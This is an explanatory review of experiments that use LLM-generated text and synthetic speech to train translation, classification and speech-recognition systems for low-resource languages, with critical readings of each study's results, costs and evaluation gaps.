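In *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs*, de Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to translate the English text of European Parliament proceedings into Basque, Scottish Gaelic, Icelandic, Georgian, Macedonian, Somali and Ukrainian. This produced at least 2 million sentence pairs per language and cost about $5,000 in total, or about $700 per language.

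Translation quality varied widely between languages. Native speakers scored 100 sentences in each of five languages, and put over 92 per cent of the Macedonian and Ukrainian ones in the top band. The one Georgian rater judged about 40 per cent of the Georgian sentences unacceptable. The team could not find raters for Scottish Gaelic or Somali. In thousands of Georgian lines, GPT-4o had written about the date its training ended instead of translating the speech it was given.

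Yet the languages with the worst data gained the most. de Gibert and colleagues measured translation out of English with ChrF, which works like BLEU but compares short runs of characters. Fine-tuning existing open translation systems on the synthetic pairs raised the score for Scottish Gaelic by 10.5 points and for Georgian by 7.5, but lowered it for Macedonian by 2.5 and for Ukrainian by 3.2. Macedonian and Ukrainian already had plenty of parallel text, and the new pairs shifted the systems towards parliamentary language. Georgian had almost no other data, so even noisy pairs helped.

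The team also matched the generated Somali to Finnish through their common English source, since the European Parliament's proceedings already exist in Finnish. Somali is one of the most widely spoken foreign languages in Finland. The matching gave nearly 2 million Finnish–Somali sentence pairs, more than most projects could collect by hand. Fine-tuning on these pairs raised one open system's score from 26.3 to 41.1 for Finnish into Somali, and from 15.9 to 37.5 for Somali into Finnish.

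Adding more of the same data helped less and less. Going from a tenth to half of the Basque pairs added 8.7 points, and using the other half added 1.4. De Gibert and colleagues conclude that future work should prioritise better and more varied data over more data. They also warn that systems trained on parliamentary speeches may do badly on informal conversation, which their encyclopaedia-style test does not cover.

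### Mixing the two sources

For three languages, the same paper trained identical systems from scratch on web-collected sentence pairs, on the synthetic pairs, and on both.

| Training pairs | Basque | Icelandic | Macedonian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 53.0 | 49.9 | 57.7 |
| Web-collected only | 54.6 | 50.6 | 62.1 |
| Both | 56.2 | 53.4 | 62.9 |

Web-collected pairs beat synthetic ones in every language, and combining the two beat using either alone. Synthetic pairs added least in Macedonian, where the web-collected data was already strong. Adding web-collected pairs to synthetic ones raised scores by 3.2 points in Basque, 3.5 in Icelandic and 5.2 in Macedonian, more than adding synthetic pairs to web-collected ones did. The web-collected pairs include machine translations, which are common online, so the table may understate what human translations would add.

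The Macedonian results also show that it matters how synthetic data is mixed in. Synthetic pairs helped when the system trained on them alongside web-collected pairs, and hurt when a later round of fine-tuning used only synthetic pairs. The systems differed in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but the results are what the theory of replacing and accumulating data would predict.

Basque language models follow the same pattern. Knafou and colleagues summarise a 2023 experiment in which a model trained only on text translated from Spanish was competitive with one trained on native Basque but did not beat it. In the same experiment, a model trained on both kinds of text did better than one trained on native text alone. Velasco and Roque trained on translated text first and native text last, instead of pooling the two, which also worked. Nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

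These runs make a good case for adding translated text when native text is limited, for general knowledge and ordinary translation. The evidence is much weaker for idiom and local knowledge. The Norwegian study had no model trained on both translated and native text, so it can't show whether a modest amount of native text would have closed the gap on idioms and quiz questions. The nearest evidence is toxicity detection in Indonesian, where native text helped at every model size, but a billion tokens of it gave much worse results than 4.3 billion. Velasco and Roque did not train a model on translated text and all 4.3 billion native tokens, so their results don't show whether the translated text would have helped, hurt or made no difference on that task.

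These experiments also used a much larger share of native text than the smallest languages have. Native text made up at least a quarter of the training data for the mixed Indonesian and Tamil models. If a developer pooled the Maltese text in *MultiSynt/MT* with the native collection, about one token in 180 would be native. Training on the native text last, or repeating it, would give it more weight, but no experiment has tested either method at that ratio.

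## Experiments with model-generated examples for fine-tuning

No project can commission billions of words for pretraining, but fine-tuning needs far fewer. A few hundred labelled sentences can be enough to train a program that sorts messages by subject, and two or three speakers could write them in about a week. Researchers can therefore compare generated examples with an equal number of human-written ones, and developers can choose between the two.

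### The first few hundred examples

Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026), in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, made this comparison in 11 languages, including Welsh, Telugu, Swahili, German and English. They gave Llama 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, ten human-labelled examples of each category and had it write 200 more. The model then removed bad examples, such as those in the wrong language, and the researchers checked some by hand. They used the remaining examples to fine-tune XLM-RoBERTa, a much smaller multilingual model, on three tasks: classifying text as positive or negative, sorting sentences by topic, and identifying what a person wants from a voice assistant. They repeated each run 20 times, then did the same with human-labelled examples.

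With up to about 100 examples, human and generated examples gave similar accuracy. Beyond that, accuracy kept rising with human examples but levelled off with generated ones. At 400 examples, the human ones were ahead by up to 10 points in low- and medium-resource languages and up to 5 points in high-resource ones. Training on generated examples also more often produced a model that did worse than chance.

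Pecher and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to a lack of variety in the generated examples. A model given ten product reviews tends to write more reviews like them, so the 300th adds little to the first hundred. They did not prompt the generator for variety, and they used a model from 2024, so a better prompt or a newer model might delay the levelling-off.

The human examples also had an advantage because they came from the same datasets as the test questions. The Romanian sentiment data is mostly product reviews and the German data is mostly comments on transport, so each human example also taught the model what the test would look like. This advantage would also matter in practice, for example to a clinic that collected messages from its own patients, but it comes partly from how well the examples fit the task rather than from who wrote them.

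The results are encouraging for projects with almost no data. In low- and medium-resource languages, about 20 generated examples were enough, on average, for a small model to match or beat the large model that wrote them. With all the generated examples, fine-tuned models in low-resource languages outscored the large model by 13 points. The small model can also run on cheap hardware. However, the comparison favored the small model a little, because it learned from text generated from ten human examples per category, while the large model classified the test items without seeing any examples. On sentiment, a very common task that large models already do well, fine-tuning on generated text never beat the generator.

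### Which recipes came closest to human data

In *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages*, a related team (Anikina, Cegin and colleagues, 2025) had already studied how best to prompt the generator. They used the same 11 languages and three tasks with four open models, two small and two large. Each model wrote 100 examples per category, which the team compared with 100 human ones.

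The researchers varied three parts of the process. The prompt could include a short description of the category, which a model had summarised from English examples. It could also include ten human examples, either in English or in the target language. The generator could then review its own output and discard weak examples, a step the team calls revision.

The best recipe for each of the three tasks used target-language examples and revision, and the one for the voice-assistant task also used a description. The F1 scores below (out of 100) are for those recipes, averaged over the four generators.

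| Task | Training examples | Average of 11 languages | English | Telugu | Welsh | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-assistant requests | Human | 92.8 | 95.3 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 89.8 |
| | Generated | 87.7 | 93.0 | 86.1 | 77.2 | 80.4 |
| Topic | Human | 84.0 | 90.0 | 80.3 | 77.0 | 76.6 |
| | Generated | 74.1 | 79.4 | 72.2 | 66.2 | 63.3 |
| Sentiment | Human | 78.3 | 81.0 | 82.5 | 58.8 | 75.1 |
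| | Generated | 71.6 | 77.2 | 72.4 | 54.4 | 60.3 |

The paper's headline figure, a gap as small as 5 per cent, is the average for voice-assistant requests. On that task, the gap is 14 points in Welsh and 9 in Swahili, and in Swahili it is even wider on the other two tasks. The gap on the topic task is about 10 points even in English, so weak language skills can't be the only cause. The generated sentences probably differ in subject and style from those in the test, as the argument about fit would suggest. The Welsh sentiment results are hard to interpret because, even with human examples, the model scored not far above the 50 or so expected from guessing.

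Target-language examples did most to narrow the gap. On voice-assistant requests, a description alone scored 82.5. Adding ten English examples per category raised this to 83.9, and ten examples in the target language raised it to 87.2. Revision then added about half a point on average, but nearly four in Welsh. On sentiment with revision, target-language examples beat English ones by almost 6 points on average and by nearly 10 in Swahili. On topics the two were about equal, probably because the topic data was translated from English.

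The voice-assistant task had ten categories, so the generator needed 100 human examples to produce 1,000 synthetic ones. Pecher and colleagues report that training on a handful of human examples alone helps less than training on the synthetic examples a model writes from them. A project that can collect only 100 sentences should therefore probably use them to generate synthetic examples. But both papers compared human examples with generated ones, and neither trained a model on the two together, which a sensible project would do. The results therefore don't show how many human examples it takes before generated ones stop helping.

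### Rewriting translated instructions

Most examples for fine-tuning multilingual assistants are translations from English. In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on this by rewriting the prompts after translation. They translated 10,000 English prompts from real users into each of 12 European languages, then had Google's Gemma 3 model make the phrasing more natural, adapt the content to the local culture, or make the task harder. In the paper's German illustration, a question about Thanksgiving side dishes becomes a question about Christmas dishes in Germany. Gemma then answered all the prompts, and the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the resulting examples.

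With more natural phrasing, the model scored 46.9 per cent on questions from local academic and professional exams, compared with 47.0 per cent with plain translations. Cultural adaptation raised the score to 50.8 per cent, and a mixture of adapted and harder prompts raised it to 51.8 per cent. On mathematics problems, the model scored 67.3 per cent with the mixture, compared with 56.2 per cent with plain translations. In open-ended writing, an AI judge preferred each rewritten version to the translated one about two times in three, and people in some of the languages also preferred the rewritten versions.

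So a developer can get more from translated data by changing its topics. Some of the gain may come from length, since the harder prompts drew answers more than twice as long, giving the model more text to learn from. The baseline was translated data, so the experiment didn't test how close the rewritten prompts come to questions that Welsh or Basque speakers would ask on their own. Gemma also rewrote the prompts, answered them and scored the quality of both, so it was unlikely to catch its own mistakes in Welsh or Basque.

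### UPDESH and its Wikipedia pages

UPDESH, by Chitale and colleagues, is the largest attempt here to go beyond translation. About 7.3 million of its 9.5 million examples are the translated reasoning exercises, and most of the other 2.15 million draw on Wikipedia pages. Qwen3, a 235-billion-parameter Chinese model, wrote questions and answers about the pages. It also turned pages into stories and then wrote instructions that could have prompted them. Other examples are conversations it wrote between invented characters, each three to five turns long.

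The team could not read millions of examples, so it filtered them with software. One check confirmed that each example was in the intended language, and another caught heavy repetition. The filters removed less than 2 per cent of most types of example, but 17 per cent of the exercises in translating from English, including many of the Assamese ones that had come out in Bengali. Neither check would detect Assamese that is grammatical but stiff.

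To look for subtler problems, 15 native speakers rated 2,000 examples in Assamese, Gujarati, Hindi, Malayalam and Punjabi. They gave about 10,000 ratings from 0 to 2 for qualities such as fluency and faithfulness to the source. Only 27 were zeros, which is reassuring about gross errors. Almost all the ratings were 2s, but this top mark covers everything from acceptable to excellent. Most examples probably had only one rater, since each received about five ratings on average and had about five qualities to rate.

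OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the same examples. It agreed with the speakers 96 to 98 per cent of the time on whether a text was toxic, but hardly any of the text was toxic, so a judge that always answered "not toxic" would have scored about as well. It agreed with them only 45 to 60 per cent of the time on fluency and on whether characters in a conversation stayed consistent. The low end of that range is not far above the third that random marking would give on a three-point scale. The speakers nearly always gave full marks, so GPT-4o must often have marked down text that they found fluent.

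Chitale and colleagues then fine-tuned two open models on UPDESH and on three other datasets. UPDESH did best overall, most clearly at translating and summarising. It also did best at translation involving 16 Indian languages that it doesn't include, such as Bhojpuri and Santali. But none of the three rivals is wholly human-written:

- Bactrian-X is a translation of English instruction sets.
- The Aya Collection mixes material from volunteers with templates and machine translation.
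- IndicAlign combines existing datasets, machine translation, synthetic conversations and some crowdsourced text.

The comparison therefore shows that UPDESH is better than these other synthetic or part-synthetic datasets, but not whether 10,000 examples written by Assamese speakers would have improved performance in Assamese more.

The team also trained models on each half of UPDESH separately. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 1.8 out of 100 on writing tests after training on only the translated reasoning exercises, compared with 32.0 after training on only the Wikipedia-based half. The team takes this as evidence that its approach beats "naive translation". A simpler explanation is that the writing tests mostly ask for translation, and only the Wikipedia-based half contains translation exercises. A model fine-tuned only on puzzles and arithmetic could easily fail for that reason.

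Chitale and colleagues compared models on questions about everyday life in India through 91,982 head-to-head contests, then converted the results into chess-style ratings. The best version of UPDESH scored 1,696 to IndicAlign's 1,659, a narrower win than on the other tests. The standard version of UPDESH scored 1,607. GPT-4o judged every contest, and the researchers acknowledge that human judges would have been a better test.

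UPDESH is better than translation because it draws on Wikipedia pages, which volunteers largely wrote. Chitale and colleagues warn that many customs of under-represented Indian communities are poorly documented there, so the data may favour well-documented urban practices over rural and minority ones.

### Generating from grammar books

Languages with hardly any Wikipedia text may still have a published grammar. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, published in July 2026, tests whether such grammars can supply training data for translation into English. It covers Kalamang, an endangered language of eastern Indonesia; Tuatschin, a dialect of Romansh in Switzerland; and Mandan, a critically endangered language of North Dakota in which a single word can express a whole phrase.

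Gemini 2.5 Flash made the new sentences by changing one word at a time in 400 example sentences from each book, following the grammar's rules. The researchers varied the part of speech they replaced, the number of new sentences per original, and whether Gemini received short rules or whole sections of the book. This gave 32 datasets per language, each with roughly 1,900 to 7,700 sentence pairs, and they fine-tuned a copy of Gemini on each one.

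The table gives scores on 500 held-out sentences from each book. The measure is ChrF++, a version of ChrF that also compares whole words.

| Method | Kalamang | Tuatschin | Mandan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model with no help | 12.0 | 22.6 | 10.9 |
| Sections of the grammar book in the prompt | 27.8 | 23.5 | 11.2 |
| Fine-tuned on the book's real example sentences | 12.7 | 26.4 | 13.1 |
| Fine-tuned on generated data, average of 32 versions | 14.7 | 25.4 | 10.4 |
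| Fine-tuned on generated data, best of 32 versions | 21.5 | 31.7 | 16.4 |

Generated sentences beat the real ones in 75 per cent of the versions for Kalamang, 59 per cent for Tuatschin and 16 per cent for Mandan. For Mandan, the average version did slightly worse than a model with no training. A developer would not know in advance which of the 32 versions to choose, and the high scores of the best ones are partly luck.

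For Kalamang, putting the grammar book in the prompt worked far better than any generated data. This fits the information argument, since the generated sentences contain nothing that isn't in the book. For the other two languages, putting the book in the prompt worked less well than fine-tuning on the book's real examples, so the best use of a grammar book varies by language.

Word-swapping can introduce errors, such as joining a Mandan ending that requires an object to a verb that can't take one. The Mandan models began to produce grammatical annotations instead of translations when trained on the largest amount of generated data. Rare grammatical forms remained scarce because the generated sentences drew mainly on common dictionary words. One Tuatschin model translated the word for "June" as "weeder" because the month's name comes from the verb for weeding.

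No native speaker reviewed this work, and the team says that without that review it can't distinguish real skill from adaptation to the test. The team tested only translation into English, so the results don't show that a model can write Kalamang, which is what people trying to revive a language would most need.

### Generating from dictionaries

In October 2026, Sinanta and colleagues had models write in the language itself, which is the harder direction. The table compares native speakers' ratings of paragraphs in Hitu and the other five languages for three kinds of prompt.

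| Language | Words in dictionary | Bare prompt | With three human examples | With examples and 300 dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 71,017 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Vietnamese | 33,968 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Javanese | 65,568 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Minangkabau | 33,149 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Acehnese | 10,638 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Hitu | 1,347 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The dictionary helps most in the languages where the model is weakest. In Vietnamese it makes the output worse, because the model already writes well and the dictionary pushes it towards valid but unusual words. Paragraphs are also harder to generate than short sentences. Five-word sentences in Acehnese scored 4.3, close to the bare prompt's score for Vietnamese.

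Nobody has reliable counts of how often people use each word in Acehnese or Minangkabau, so the team gave every entry the frequency of its English equivalent in Google Books. A Minangkabau word for something common in West Sumatra but rare in English books would seldom reach the prompt, and the generated text would reflect English word frequencies.

This method also needs more speakers than the term "human-curated vocabulary" suggests. One person wrote the examples in each language, two people rated the output, and linguists or communities had already compiled the dictionaries. All six languages use the Latin script and five are related, so the results may not carry over to a language with a different script or much longer words.

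### Who checks the examples

Developers who can't read a language often choose the biggest or best-known model to write training examples in it. Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026) tested this practice in *Polyglot Teachers*. They had ten models write 1.4 million examples in Arabic, Czech, German, Spanish, Indonesian and Japanese, fine-tuned 240 smaller models on them, and scored each of the ten on the quality of its text and the performance of the models fine-tuned on that text.

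Model size did not predict which models generated good training examples. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 ranked first and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 ranked ninth. A language's share of Common Crawl was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.89 with the scores. That correlation rests on only six languages, all with far more web text than Hitu or Ekpeye, but it suggests that generated examples are least useful in the languages with the least text, where the gaps are largest. For truly low-resource languages, Miranda and colleagues recommend combining generated data with targeted collection.

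They then tested their advice on Tagalog, using a benchmark built for the Philippines. A small model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples from GPT-4o mini scored 47.7, barely ahead of one fine-tuned on 10,000 public Tagalog examples, at 47.2. With Gemma 3 as the generator, it scored 49.5. About 80 per cent of the pool the public examples came from is partly machine-made, so this experiment, like UPDESH, lacks a human baseline.

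One native speaker, a co-author of the study, rated 50 Tagalog examples from each of three generators without knowing which was which. Gemma 3 scored 4.1 out of 5 for fluency and 4.2 for cultural accuracy. The study's automatic formula ranked Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, above GPT-4o mini, but the speaker rated Aya Expanse higher for cultural accuracy (3.3 against 2.7) and lower for fluency (2.5 against 2.8). A formula that combines several kinds of quality can hide a drop in one of them, and here only the speaker's ratings showed the lower fluency.

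Swahili sentiment data received even less checking. For *Synthetic Data Generation Pipeline for Low-Resource Swahili Sentiment Analysis*, Gyamfi, Kondoro and colleagues (2026) had two models write 50,000 texts from randomly combined instructions for topic, mood, tone and length. GPT-4o mini scored each text out of 10, and the team kept the 47,980 (96 per cent) that scored 5 or more.

One native speaker checked 126 texts and agreed with the intended sentiment label for 81 per cent. With a sample that small, the true figure could easily be seven points higher or lower. If 81 per cent is about right, roughly 9,000 texts in the final dataset have the wrong label. In one of the paper's examples, the random instructions asked for a positive review in a sarcastic tone, and the model wrote a bitter complaint about an app. The judge gave it zero for matching the intended sentiment but 5 for overall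 quality, so it stayed in the dataset as a positive review.

The speaker also found proverbs that were correct Swahili but made no sense where they appeared. The instructions asked for cultural references wherever they would fit, and the models could put a proverb into something like a technical error report. An automatic check for cultural content would reward this, and the judge gave full marks for cultural relevance to several angry complaints stuffed with proverbs.

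Fine-tuning on nearly 48,000 synthetic examples raised four models' F1 scores on real Swahili posts from 0.12–0.25 to 0.29–0.32. Gyamfi and colleagues call this a substantial improvement, but the test has three classes, so random guessing would score about 0.3 and the fine-tuned models performed roughly at chance. The study has no comparison with human-labelled posts. The team also notes that the method needs a model that can already write the language, which rules out most of the world's languages.

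Across these studies, native speakers saw only a tiny part of what the models wrote:

| Study | Generated text | Native speakers who rated it | Texts they rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chitale and colleagues | 9.5 million examples, 13 Indian languages and English | 15, covering five languages | 2,000 |
| Sinanta and colleagues | 54,000 texts, six languages | 2 per language | 4,860 |
| Miranda and colleagues | 1.4 million examples in six languages, plus Tagalog | 1, for Tagalog | 150 |
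| Gyamfi and colleagues | 50,000 Swahili texts | 1 | 126 |
| *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* | Up to 7,660 sentence pairs per run, three languages | None | None |

A model judged every text outside the small sample, so the quality of the whole dataset depends on a model that few people have tested as a judge. The sample's size is not a problem in itself, since one person could rate 500 Swahili texts in a few days, which would cut the margin of error to about three and a half points.

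Such a judge can be useful in some languages. When Sinanta and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with their two raters on Acehnese texts, its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with the raters' average, not much below the raters' correlation of 0.77 with each other. In Hitu, the raters' correlation with each other was 0.49 and the judge's correlation with them was 0.15, so its rankings were close to useless. The judge also overrated fluency by about 0.4 points in Vietnamese and Javanese, 0.6 in Minangkabau and Acehnese, and 1.2 in Hitu.

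This error is the opposite of the one in UPDESH, where GPT-4o seems to have been harsher than the speakers. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction and has to check each judge against speakers of each language. Both judges are now old, and newer models probably do better in Gujarati or Vietnamese. But they will improve least in languages like Hitu, where there is little text to learn from and where Sinanta and colleagues found native speakers hardest to recruit.

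## Experiments with synthetic speech

Speech recognisers are easier to test than models that write Hitu or Acehnese. Researchers can run a recogniser on real recordings and count its mistakes, without needing a speaker or another model to judge the output. The usual measure, word error rate, divides the number of errors by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100 per cent because a recogniser can add words that nobody said.

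Making the training data usually takes two models, one to write sentences and one to read them aloud. DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) tried this on a large scale in *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*. They worked at the software company Dimagi and at CLEAR Global, which runs a network of more than 100,000 volunteer linguists.

### Sentences for the machine to read

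The team had OpenAI and Anthropic models write short sentences in ten African languages, and native-speaking linguists rated the sentences from 1 to 7 for readability and naturalness. The best model averaged between 5.5 and 6.1 in eight of the languages, but 3.6 in Kinande and 2.7 in Kanuri. Small trials in two further languages, Yemba and Ewondo, gave very poor results. A rating of 5 still allows for some awkwardness, as in the paper's English example, "Many foods from community can help us health-wise."

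The ratings are less reliable than they look, because most languages had two or three raters and Hausa had one. When ten linguists rated the same Kanuri sentences, three ranked GPT-4o's first and seven ranked them last. The lead reviewer explained that GPT-4o had written good Hausa, a larger language of the same region, so the three linguists had given high marks to text in the wrong language.

The generated text was also repetitive, with only 37 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 700,000 Chichewa sentences being distinct. For the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 86 per cent of 530,400 sentences were distinct.

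### Replacing half of the Hausa recordings

The team then synthesised speech in Hausa, Chichewa and Dholuo, a language of East Africa. Because the NaijaVoices project had already collected 579 hours of usable Hausa recordings, the team could hold the training total at 500 hours and vary how much of it was real. The table gives word error rates on three sets of real recordings, with synthetic speech from XTTS, the better of two speech synthesisers.

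| Hausa training speech | FLEURS | NaijaVoices | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real hours | 30.2 | 24.1 | 19.5 |
| 100 real + 400 synthetic | 28.6 | 24.6 | 18.0 |
| 250 real hours | 27.8 | 23.0 | 19.0 |
| 250 real + 250 synthetic | 26.2 | 22.9 | 18.7 |
| 500 real hours | 26.9 | 22.5 | 17.9 |

The paper's main result is that a recogniser trained on the half-synthetic mix performed as well as one trained on 500 hours of real speech. But the results would also have matched if the recogniser had stopped improving after the first 100 hours, whatever filled the other 400. The first recogniser the team tried did no better with 500 real hours than with 50, so the team also trained its final choice on 100 and 250 real hours alone. Errors kept falling as real speech was added, so the team concluded that the recogniser had not stopped improving.

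Error rates fell very slowly, though, once the recogniser had 250 hours of real speech. Another 250 real hours cut the error by 0.9, 0.5 and 1.1 points on the three tests, while adding 250 synthetic hours instead cut it by 1.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Most of these differences are within the margin of error. The added synthetic speech did match the added real speech, but the first 250 real hours account for nearly all of the recogniser's accuracy.

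The biggest gain from synthetic data was on FLEURS, a multilingual test of read sentences. The team had drawn half of its 34 writing themes from the most common topics in that dataset, which may have helped.

Too much synthetic speech could also increase errors. With 100 hours of real speech and 400 hours from the other synthesiser, YourTTS, the error on NaijaVoices rose from 24.1 to 27.3 per cent. Yet native speakers had rated YourTTS easier to understand than XTTS, at 4.5 out of 5 against 3.7. The voice that listeners find easier to understand is evidently not always the better one for training a recogniser.

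Training on all 579 real hours plus 450 or 993 synthetic hours gave the lowest error rates on most measures. The team did not train on the 579 real hours alone, so the extra 79 real hours may account for some of the gain.

### Chichewa and Dholuo

Few African languages have close to 500 hours of speech data. Chichewa had 34 usable hours and Dholuo had 19, so the team added synthetic speech to all the real speech.

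| Synthetic hours per real hour | Chichewa, FLEURS | Chichewa, Zambezi Voice | Dholuo, FLEURS | Dholuo, Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.4 | 19.8 | 26.9 | 30.7 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 19.9 | 27.2 | 28.8 |
| 2 | 33.4 | 18.5 | 29.4 | 29.3 |
| 3 | 34.1 | 20.3 | – | – |
| 4 | 34.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 30.2 |
| 9 | 33.0 | 18.7 | – | – |

DeRenzi and colleagues report that using two hours of synthetic speech for every real hour improved Chichewa speech recognition by about 6.5 per cent in relative terms, although the improvement calculated from the error rates is closer to 6 per cent. The recogniser got one more word right in every 50 to 80.

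The team calls the Chichewa gains consistent, but they are consistent only on FLEURS. On Zambezi Voice, three of the five mixes did worse than using no synthetic speech. There is no obvious reason why four synthetic hours per real hour should hurt and nine should help, so the results probably vary by a point or two from run to run, which is about the size of the reported gain. In Dholuo, synthetic speech lowered the word error rate on one test but never on the other.

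### What the test sets got wrong

The team also asked native speakers to check words that the recognisers seemed to keep getting wrong. In Hausa and Dholuo, none of the 39 cases they checked was the recogniser's mistake. The Hausa recogniser had usually written special letters such as ɗ and ƙ where the test transcript had a plain d or k, and in four cases the transcript was wrong. In Dholuo, most differences were between two accepted spellings, such as "sa" and "saa". In Chichewa, only 2 of 20 cases were false alarms.

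These were the most frequent errors, so they don't show what share of all errors is false. But the Hausa and Dholuo recognisers are better than their scores, and error rates for different languages aren't directly comparable. False errors may also distort the comparison between real and synthetic speech. If a language model spells words differently from the people who transcribed the test recordings, a recogniser trained on its sentences will be marked wrong on words it recognised correctly.

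### The cost

DeRenzi and colleagues estimate that real speech costs more than $100 to $150 an hour to collect, even in the best case. At those rates, 500 hours would cost $50,000 to $75,000. The half-synthetic mix would cost about half as much, because they estimate that synthetic speech costs under 1 per cent as much as real speech, so its 250 synthetic hours would add less than $400.

The saving could be larger. The NaijaVoices organisers put the full cost of collecting speech in three languages at more than $600,000. Split evenly among the languages, that is about $345 per hour of Hausa. At that rate, 500 real hours would cost about $172,500 and the mix about $87,000.

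Both calculations leave out fixed costs, such as a platform for collecting recordings or the development of a speech synthesiser. The synthetic figure covers only computing and fees for the language model, so it excludes the linguists' time and the cost of the existing Bible recordings on which the team trained its synthesisers. A team working on a language without such recordings would have to make some first.

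A project with 250 hours of real speech can spend a few hundred dollars on synthetic speech or at least $25,000 on another 250 real hours. In the Hausa experiment, either addition cut the error rate by less than a point on average across the three tests. For Chichewa, the 68 synthetic hours in the best mix cost about $100, which would pay for at most one hour of recording. At that price, synthetic speech is worth trying even for a small and uncertain gain, provided the project has real recordings to test whether it helped.

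### The same scripts read by people and machines

Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller comparison in India, reported in *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of Synthetic Speech Data for ASR Fine-tuning*. They had a large collection of spontaneous speech and another of people reading scripts aloud. They synthesised the same scripts in cloned voices, which imitate a real person from a short recording, and fine-tuned OpenAI's Whisper on different combinations of these data. The table gives average word error rates on real recordings.

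| Training speech | Hindi | Kannada | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 126.5 | 134.1 | 184.8 |
| Scripts read by machine | 42.7 | 68.5 | 64.0 |
| Scripts read by people | 34.4 | 50.0 | 48.4 |
| Spontaneous speech | 33.6 | 55.0 | 54.8 |
| Spontaneous speech + machine reading | 28.5 | 49.9 | 47.6 |
| Spontaneous speech + human reading | 27.6 | 44.1 | 40.7 |

Synthetic speech helped in all three languages, both alone and when added to real speech. Added to spontaneous speech, it gave 84 per cent of the gain from human readers in Hindi but only about half in Kannada and Telugu. The synthesiser already supported Hindi, but the team had to adapt it to each of the other two languages using about 100 hours of studio recordings. Hindi also started with about five times as much spontaneous speech, so synthetic speech again came closest to matching human readers in the language that needed extra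 data least.

Neither kind of reading helped much on the test of spontaneous speech. The largest gain was 2.7 points, from human readers in Telugu. Projects to transcribe conversation may therefore need recordings of real conversations.

A smaller Romanian experiment, *RO-N3WS* (2026), compared three hours of real speech, three hours of synthetic speech and an even mix of the two. Real speech beat synthetic speech on every kind of recording, but the mix did better than real speech alone on films. Synthetic speech lagged most on emotional material such as children's stories.

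### Whose voices are missing

DeRenzi and colleagues used Bible recordings with only male readers, so all of their synthetic speech is male. This might have made the recogniser worse at understanding women.

On NaijaVoices, the recogniser trained on 500 real hours got 21.4 per cent of women's words wrong and 23.1 per cent of men's. With the half-synthetic mix, the error rates were 22.2 and 23.4 per cent. The recogniser still did better on women's speech, and the team found no sign that male synthetic voices had created a bias against women, but women's error rate rose more than men's. On Common Voice, a volunteer collection, women's error rate rose from 13.2 to 17.9 per cent while men's fell slightly, although that test has only 34 recordings of women. The paper doesn't break down the results by gender for 250 real hours alone, so the male voices may not have caused these increases.

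Nobody can compare how well the recogniser understands men and women in the other two languages, because the Dholuo tests contain only women, one Chichewa test contains only men, and the other Chichewa test doesn't record gender. The Chichewa scores therefore give little idea of how well the recogniser would understand a pregnant woman in Malawi.

Voice cloning offers a way to include missing speakers. In *Recognizing Every Voice*, Joshi, George and colleagues (2025) worked with rural Bhojpuri-speaking women in northern India, whose household duties and limited mobility make long recording sessions difficult. From 39 minutes of speech by 100 women, they generated 100 hours of Bhojpuri in those women's voices. They tested speech recognisers on 72 minutes of real speech from 51 other women.

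The average error rate fell from 33.8 to 29.1 per cent, but synthetic Bhojpuri accounts for only 1.8 points of the 4.7-point drop. Adding real Hindi recordings gave 0.5 points, and adding 100 hours of synthetic Hindi, cloned from the voices of rural Hindi-speaking women, gave 2.4. The team attributes the larger gain from synthetic Hindi to better and more varied text. GPT-4o wrote some of the Bhojpuri sentences in English, and Google Translate then translated them.

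The team had another 15 hours of transcribed speech but couldn't train on it, because it came from the same women as the test recordings. The study therefore doesn't show whether 15 hours of real speech would have worked better than 100 hours of synthetic speech.

### Children, impaired speech and Sudanese Arabic

Three experiments compared synthetic speech with real speech from under-served groups. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 80 English-speaking children. In *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning*, Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of eight people with dysarthria, which is slurred or effortful speech caused by conditions such as cerebral palsy, using one sentence from each person. In *Doing More with Less*, Mansour (2026)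 used a synthesiser trained on formal Arabic to read Sudanese social media posts aloud. Each study fine-tuned versions of Whisper and tested them on real speech.

| Speakers | No fine-tuning | Synthetic only | Real only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 19.8 | 16.4 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| People with dysarthria | 31.6 | 26.0 | 24.4 | 25.1 |
| Sudanese Arabic, small model | 109 | 150 | 67.3 | 67.4 |
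| Sudanese Arabic, medium model | 84.3 | 71.6 | 62.5 | 99.5 |

Real speech gave the best result in every row, and adding synthetic speech to it never lowered the average. The 99.5 is probably an anomaly, since the same model scored 57.0 on a second test, but 57.0 is still worse than the 54.0 it scored with real speech alone.

The information argument helps explain the children's result. The cloned children's voices read transcripts of the same real recordings, so the synthetic speech contained almost no new information. In the Indian experiment, the synthetic speech used new texts, and it helped when added to real speech.

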